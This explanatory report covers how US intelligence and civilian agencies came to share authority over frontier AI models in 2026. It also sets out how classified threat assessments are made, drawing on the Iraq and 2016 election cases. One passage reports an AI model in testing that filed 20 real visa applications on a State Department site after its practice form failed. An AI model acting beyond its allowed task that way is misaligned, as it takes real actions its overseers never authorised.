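# Intelligence agencies in AI governance: classified threat assessments and stable rules

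## Which agencies and regulators are involved, and how did they get here?

Governments have begun to influence whether, when and to whom companies may release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, intelligence and military agencies now share that work with civilian ones. Officials worry most about hacking, because the strongest models find flaws in widely used software faster than defenders can repair them. Agencies that deal with foreign hackers hold much of the evidence on that danger and keep it secret. Companies, and the civilian bodies that usually regulate them, want published standards that last long enough to plan by.

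On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, to use a classified test to decide whether a model hacks well enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can refuse to give the government early access to such a model but cannot refuse the designation, an objection raised by Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which had been publishing its findings. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing altogether. He praised the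 NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the centre's research appear "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

### The security agencies

The NSA is part of both the US intelligence community and the Department of Defense, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. It collects foreign signals intelligence by intercepting communications and getting into other countries' networks, and it protects the government's classified and military systems. The NSA also says it "enables computer network operations", a phrase that covers hacking as well as defence.

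The agency therefore wants frontier models for its own use. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The same article cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was already trying out Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public. Staff were using it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency learns from this work what the models do on real networks, but it also gains a stake in them, which a regulator would normally avoid having in a product it judges. In September, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to reorganise the agency around five mission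 centres, beginning in October.

US Cyber Command is the military command for offensive and defensive cyber operations. One general leads both it and the NSA, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". General Joshua Rudd, a former Delta Force commander, has held both posts since the Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29 on 10 March 2026. President Trump had fired the previous director, General Timothy Haugh, almost a year earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had held up Rudd's nomination over concerns about his experience and his understanding of the limits on surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026). The officer who rules on whether a model is dangerous therefore also commands the units that might use it against an adversary, and the president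 can dismiss him. Cyber Command's budget request for AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to budget documents cited by Matishak (2026) in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.

The Director of National Intelligence, currently Jay Clayton, coordinates the intelligence community but does not command the NSA, which answers to the defence secretary. Executive Order 14409 gives the director no part in designating models. Clayton gained a larger role in October 2026, when Trump chose him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI).

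The order requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, who runs a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity. Sean Cairncross held that job while the administration carried out the order, and he clashed at times with colleagues and technology executives over how far oversight should go. In November 2026 the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in the Hindustan Times.

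### The civilian agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and banks defend theirs. It can give orders to federal agencies through Binding Operational Directives but has few powers over private companies. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* describes the directive CISA issued on 10 June 2026 as partly a response to the speed at which AI now finds and exploits flaws. The NSA director must also consult CISA's director before designating a model, though it is doubtful how much weight that carries. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) noted that in April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview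 while CISA did not. In November, senators questioned Trump's nominee to run CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Department of Commerce, administers export controls and decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence before they leave the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States may also require a licence, because the law treats it as a "deemed export". BIS can publish a rule that applies to everyone or send a single company what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Companies that disobey face fines and, in serious cases, prosecution. Although BIS is part of a civilian department, it acts on national security grounds and consults the defence, state and energy departments about licences. An export-control dispute accompanied the administration's restriction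 of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

The testing centre in Senator Budd's letter is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which writes voluntary standards and has no enforcement role. CAISI's main business is pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the developer makes it available. Testers may measure what the model can do and try to defeat its safeguards, which are meant to make it refuse or block dangerous uses. In November 2026 the centre was using a longer name, which appears in the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change was probably due to a presidential order that replaces "artificial intelligence"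 with "super intelligence" in federal usage. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with that order. Most documents from 2025 and 2026 use the shorter name.

According to NIST's page, the centre is responsible for "unclassified evaluations" of models that may threaten national security, and its priorities are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Being unclassified distinguishes this work from the NSA's more clearly than subject matter does, because both bodies test models for hacking ability.

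### Counterparts in Britain and the European Union

Three British bodies are involved. GCHQ is the country's signals intelligence agency and a close partner of the NSA. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, advises companies and the public on defending their systems. The AI Security Institute, in the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the institute, so British intelligence appears to have reached the model through a civilian body.

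In the European Union the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, a published law.

### How information becomes classified

American officials classify information when they judge that its disclosure would harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out three levels based on the expected harm: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Only officials with delegated authority can make the initial decision to classify information, and they must be able to describe the damage they expect. To read classified information, a person must pass a background investigation to get a security clearance and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular information.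 Intelligence that could reveal a source or method goes into further compartments, so two people with the same clearance may see different files.

An AI company needs clearances for both its premises and its people before it can hold classified papers, and as a rule only US citizens qualify for personal clearances. Some of the researchers who built a model may therefore not be allowed to read the government's assessment of it. Hickok (2026) raises that possibility in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, and adds that security staff at many companies running critical infrastructure will not see the results either. She also grants that there is good reason for secrecy, since an adversary with the test could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. The executive order tells agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate"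 but does not define the phrase.

### How a civilian rule comes about

A civilian regulator is a public body outside defence and intelligence that applies published rules to companies, which can challenge it in court. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most of this work. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over some subject. The agency drafts a rule, and a White House office reviews it if it is significant. The agency then publishes the draft with its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The agency must answer the significant comments before it publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. A company that objects can sue. The court examines the agency's record and can strike the rule down as arbitrary or as outside the statute,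 and the losing side can appeal. This process can easily take more than a year for a contested rule.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report quarterly on their training runs, security and safety test results. It invited comments for a month but had not issued a final rule when the executive order behind the proposal was revoked in January 2025.

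Executive Order 14409 instructs agencies and leaves companies free to take part or not. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out any mandatory licence for new models and states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The second clause is standard, but here it means that a developer cannot use the order itself to contest a designation. Although export controls do bind companies, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts those controls from the public comment and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. As of July 2026, federal law offered no general alternative. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies only bills and a discussion draft that would make testing before release compulsory.

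### From the Biden order to December 2026

Civilian agencies led at first. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was public, so a company could tell from its own records whether it had to report. The same order led to the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor at NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release in return for advice on safety, SC Media reported. Britain's institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the results to the Americans. The Congressional Research Service observes, however, that the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency and did not cover every frontier developer.

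Trump repealed the Biden order on 20 January 2025. His early orders aimed for fewer rules of any kind. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists one from three days later that told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and another from December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The word "safety" also disappeared from the institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI in June. Announcing the American change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in a Commerce Department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later, the administration's reason for taking an interest in unreleased models was national security.

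CAISI continued its work under the new name. It renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 NIST announced further ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. But that same month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the evaluations. The June order largely settled the matter. It gave the designation to the NSA director and the design of the programme to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and NIST is one of the bodies they consult.

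CAISI kept publishing after the first report of the clampdown. In November 2026, NIST's page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after that report. Whatever instruction the centre received evidently still allowed it to publish work on foreign models.

CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office now also issue joint public warnings. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) covered one on 2 December about AI companies' discoveries and the security of some encryption in current use.

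| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with NIST's AI Safety Institute |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump repeals the Biden order |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute CAISI |
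| 10 March 2026 | The Senate confirms General Rudd as head of the NSA and Cyber Command |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 2026 | The administration restricts Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| October 2026 | Trump names Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force |
| 2 December 2026 | The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issue their encryption warning |

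## Why is authority over AI moving to national security agencies?

The lead role in evaluating frontier models passed from NIST to the NSA between President Biden's 2023 order and President Trump's June 2026 order. There are five possible explanations, and more than one can be true. Models learned to hack, which is the NSA's specialty. Few civilian agencies have staff with security clearances and comparable skills. Congress has passed no general AI law, so the government relies on the security powers it already has. The security agencies are also customers who want the best models. Finally, officials see AI as a race with China. The models' growing hacking ability best explains the timing of the change, and the lack of a general law best explains its form.

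### Models learned to hack

The NSA has spent decades finding flaws in software and breaking codes, so a model that can do either falls within its field. By April 2026 Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a broad release, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Not everyone accepted that reasoning. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, created a designation that applies only to models above a threshold of hacking ability. This narrow scope suggests the administration was not simply trying to put intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy.

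Later events also fit this explanation. On the day of the joint encryption warning in December 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that should also withstand quantum computers, Matishak and Martin reported. It advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", but the agencies said in the joint warning that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly. The NSA both designs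 and breaks codes, so companies that make such discoveries have good reason to take them there.

The NSA's hacking skills explain why it has a part in the work, but not why Trump put it ahead of CAISI, which was already testing models for hacking. The administration also worries about biological weapons and about models that escape their developers' control, and the NSA has no special knowledge of either.

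### Few civilian bodies have cleared experts

To judge how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, testers may need to compare it with what foreign hackers can already do, or test the model on security flaws the government has kept secret. The NSA employs many people cleared to see that material. Civilian agencies have less expertise and can lose it more easily. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, was head of safety at the Commerce Department's testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and is now only an adviser there (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This is only one case, but losing a well-known researcher affects a small centre more than it would affect the NSA.

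But Commerce employees can hold clearances too, and Britain's intelligence services got access to Mythos through a civilian institute. The American security agencies are also short of AI specialists. In June Trump told them to use special hiring and pay powers and to start a "Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government.

The White House has since drawn the testing centre closer. In November 2026 the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The government could have closed much of the expertise gap with money and security clearances, so the gap alone is a weak explanation for where the authority went.

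### Congress has passed no general AI law

Congress has not passed a law that broadly regulates how companies develop or use AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Without such a law, a civilian agency cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing. But a president can give orders to the agencies under him and use older defence and trade laws, including those on export controls. Biden's reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

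The lack of a law explains why the White House so often makes AI policy as a security measure. The NSA has still gained little power over companies, because Executive Order 14409 leaves early access to models voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warned that this arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

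Congress does legislate on AI inside the security agencies, through provisions attached to the large defence bill it passes almost every year. One provision in the bill enacted on 18 December 2025 deals with chief AI officers in the intelligence community and requires agencies to track how well their AI systems perform, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Another provision, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, gives the Pentagon a committee on the evaluation and adoption of advanced AI, chaired jointly by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress has been building up AI work in the defence and intelligence agencies while leaving civilian regulators without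 a general mandate.

That could change. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 will investigate the technology companies. A general law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The agencies want the best models for themselves

Three days after the executive order, on 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, known as NSPM-11. The order concerns models that might be dangerous, whereas the memorandum concerns the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. The text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four "pillars":

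- **Adoption:** agencies must work with companies to put the most advanced frontier models in front of national security staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products will not do.
- **Assurance:** they must test that systems are reliable and controllable. They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade a system the military depends on, or change it materially without the government's approval.
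- **Accountability:** they may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Trump gave the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing procedures, with the aim of closing the gap between the models available to the public and to security staff. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The assurance rule was probably influenced by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

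In the White House memorandum Trump also told the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their models from theft. The centre can share intelligence on threats, run joint mock attacks and help vet employees. The NSA is therefore supposed to protect, buy from and judge the same companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, raised a different objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

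The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026. Its parent department, the Pentagon, had already classed Anthropic as a security risk and had been trying since February to shut the company out as a supplier, The Decoder reported. The NSA evidently wanted the model enough to use it while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to all the models, referring to talks with developers about the voluntary testing programme. Access could mean using a company's online service, running a model on the government's own computers, or testing the security of classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Kosiba did not say which companies were involved, whether any had shown the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the programme was fully running. He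 said people would always check the models' output for compliance with the law. The programme gives officials a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

The agencies' own demand for AI models, however, is a less convincing motive for the transfer of authority. The NSA had Mythos Preview before Trump signed the order, so it did not need the power to designate models to get one. An agency that wants to use a model quickly also gains little from declaring it too dangerous, unless the restriction applies only to others. NSPM-11 is plainly about agencies' needs as customers, but no public evidence shows that those needs decided who would test models for danger.

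### Rivalry with China

Trump has resisted new AI regulation and put staying ahead of China first, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Clayton, the intelligence director, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of American adversaries, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). NSPM-11 put this idea into practice by requiring the intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting and analysing information about foreign AI. It also requires the NSA to help companies stop "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese scholars noticed the change, and Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) discusses the memorandum alongside the June order.

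Rivalry explains the policy's language better than it explains the division of labour between agencies. It was already intense under Biden, whose October 2024 national security memorandum on AI made NIST's institute the main contact for developers who agreed to voluntary testing and gave the NSA the narrower job of running classified tests of hacking ability. NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum. The White House faced the same competitor when it issued each document, so rivalry cannot explain why the civilian institute lost its leading place. Fear of falling behind also gives officials a reason to restrict developers as little as possible, which may be why testing remains voluntary.

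### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced that Clayton would chair a new body to coordinate federal AI policy. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Their remit includes dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

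Clayton is an unusual choice if a security official was put in charge for expertise in intelligence or AI. Before the Senate confirmed him as intelligence director in 2026, he had been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In a CNBC interview on 30 September he called super intelligence "a national security issue" and rejected a pause in development because other countries would carry on. He also said that existing consumer protection and product liability law, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, could deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared AI with aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and its safety.

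Product liability law lets people sue the maker of a defective product that has hurt them. Courts apply it after the harm, mostly under state law, and hear much of the evidence in public, which makes it very different from a classified designation. On 17 October, Clayton applied the idea to autonomous systems, saying that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he also described the government as "the cop on the beat" and said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Requiring every developer to report incidents would probably take more than the existing laws he had praised in September.

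The Force's first case was an incident at Anthropic. A model in testing was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

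At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Michael in charge of a reporting system. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

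The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Counted from Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which gives 12 February. The charter also allows an extension, according to the newsletter The White Rabbit Report (2026), in *The Task Force Is Real*, which cites a copy obtained by Politico.

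### How far the shift goes

The Force can recommend and coordinate, but it cannot write binding rules or fine anyone. Three of its four leaders come from outside the intelligence community, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described its focus as using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies agreed to dates for carrying out their voluntary accord with the White House. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, explained that Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. Clayton would know this model from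 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such bodies in finance.

Civilian departments also do some of the work. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws that Trump ordered in June, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run it in fiscal 2027. On 16 October NIST joined the NSA and CISA in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents during model training. It is less clear how independent the civilian work is, because the testing centre's staff report informally to the White House. Much of the authority that has left the civilian agencies may have gone to the president's staff rather than to the intelligence agencies.

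The FTC is the clearest exception. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. This is ordinary civilian regulation, in which the FTC can demand documents but must persuade a judge if a company refuses. However, the FTC's chairman also sits on the Force, where he helps manage a voluntary accord with some of the companies under investigation.

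The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also takes over the work of the team formed in January to challenge state AI laws, which California and other states have continued to pass.

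## What is a classified threat assessment, and how certain can it be?

A threat assessment is a judgement of what an adversary or a technology could do, how likely that is, and how strong the evidence is. The case for restricting a model on national security grounds rests on such a judgement, and outsiders seldom see more than its conclusion. Agencies developed their methods to study foreign governments that hide what they are doing. A frontier model is easier to examine, because testers can run it as often as they like. But tests only show what the model can do, so officials still have to infer whether hostile hackers would obtain it, use it and do damage they could not have done otherwise.

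### From raw reports to a finished judgement

Agencies first collect information by intercepting communications, recruiting informants, taking satellite photographs, breaking into networks and reading public sources. Specialists decrypt and translate the material and pass it on in reports, which usually describe the source without naming it. Analysts then compare the reports with what they already know and draft a judgement.

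In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate information from their own assumptions, consider other plausible explanations, and keep policy preferences out of their judgements. An ombuds hears complaints from analysts who think someone has slanted the work. British analysts follow similar rules on assumptions and uncertainty in the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment).

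When a question concerns several agencies, they coordinate the draft. The most formal American assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, assigns the drafting and runs the review. Analysts from the agencies go through the text together, and an agency that still disagrees can include its dissent. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on Iraq, quotes an Energy Department analyst who said the process normally takes four to six months, with "a little bit of blood on the floor". By comparison, the June order gives officials up to 30 days with a model.

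Much intelligence never goes through this process. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that the best analysis often reaches officials in an email or a phone call, and that analysts seldom use the official probability scale.

### Why agencies protect sources and methods

A published conclusion can reveal its source. If three people attended a meeting and Washington describes their conversation, the host knows that one of them talked or someone was listening. The informant may go to prison or be killed, and the people under surveillance will change their phones. An agency that explains how it got into a foreign network shows the owner what to repair, and a public list of the weaknesses in American networks would help anyone who wants to attack them.

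Agencies can sometimes publish a judgement and still protect the source. Britain's Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, tweeted President Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine, and kept publishing assessments during the war. Readers could not see the evidence, but they could compare the assessments with events. An assessment that leads a government to restrict an AI model is harder to check, because the restriction may prevent the harm that would have proved the assessment right.

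### Likelihood and confidence

Words such as "possible" mean different things to different readers. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by Sherman Kent, describes a 1951 case in which the CIA's estimates office called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Kent, who later ran the office, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

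Both governments now tie such words to numbers. The table compares Directive 203 with the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
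| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The scales differ most near the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds more worrying. Unlike the American scale, the British one also leaves gaps between its ranges. The UK government says it prefers words to single percentages because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and an exact figure would look more precise than it is.

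Confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate, not the likelihood of the event. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. Someone who knows only that the coin is bent, but not which way, would also have to say that heads has an even chance, but with low confidence. One more toss would hardly affect the first estimate but should change the second.

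American and British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low. British analysts consider the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last factor would tend to lower confidence in judgements about AI, since a new model can make a judgement about the strongest hacking tool obsolete within weeks. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because someone who reads "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high".

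### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, senators who were about to vote on war with Iraq asked for an estimate of its weapons programmes, and the agencies produced one in three weeks. Many officials read only the summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002). It stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and as a judgment that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade unless stopped.

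The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explaining Uncertainties* lists Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons among the judgements in which the agencies had high confidence. They had only moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding the evidence inadequate. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Energy Department experts considered the tubes poorly suited to that use, and the State Department's bureau thought they were most likely for artillery rockets.

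After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no substantial chemical stockpiles, no biological stockpiles and no evidence that the country had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. The presidential WMD Commission (2005) examined the failure and told President Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its *Case Study* traces the error partly to bad sources. Almost all the information on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts trusted him because his stories fitted what they already believed.

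The agencies had reason to be suspicious of Iraq. In November 1990 they had expected Iraq to take until the late 1990s to build a nuclear weapon, and after the Gulf War they discovered it had been much closer. By 2002 their suspicion had become a presumption. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts took Iraq's explanation for a cover story. The commission complained that the analysts had built a theory almost nobody could disprove. AI evaluators face a similar temptation. When a test finds no dangerous ability, it is reasonable to wonder whether the testers tried hard enough, but an evaluator who always assumes they did not can never clear a model.

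The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements. Haste did some harm. CIA analysts told the Senate committee that they would have preferred "we assess that Baghdad has" these weapons to the unqualified statement in the summary. But the committee concluded that more time would not have removed the fundamental flaws.

The public knew even less about the doubts. On 4 October 2002, three days after the estimate, the CIA director published an unclassified paper whose key judgements were almost identical, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. But the CIA's paper left out many qualifying phrases and did not name the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, compared the two versions and found "striking differences". In June 2004 the CIA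 released a copy of the estimate to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that requests government records, but only 14 of the 93 pages had any text.

The estimate led directly to one reform. The National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, has pointed out that the estimate never explained what its confidence levels meant. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

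### Russian interference in the 2016 election

In late 2016 President Obama ordered an assessment of Russian activity in that year's election. The most highly classified version is dated 30 December 2016, and the agencies published a shorter one in January 2017. The CIA, FBI and NSA all had high confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, but the NSA had only moderate confidence in that judgement.

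The NSA had doubts about the evidence but did not claim that Putin was neutral, according to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). The judgement depended heavily on one secret CIA report, which other intelligence did not corroborate and which could be read another way. A senior CIA officer said of a key clause in the report that "five people read it five ways". The assessment defined high confidence as generally requiring good information from several sources, so the reviewers thought the NSA's rating fitted the standards better.

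They also found that secrecy had weakened the checking of the assessment. The CIA's drafters had less than a week to write it. Most of the other participants first saw the crucial report on 19 December, at the only coordination meeting, and some managers could read only parts of the draft. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had been largely right about Iraq's nuclear programme, did not take part. The reviewers wrote that wider access would "almost certainly" have produced more debate.

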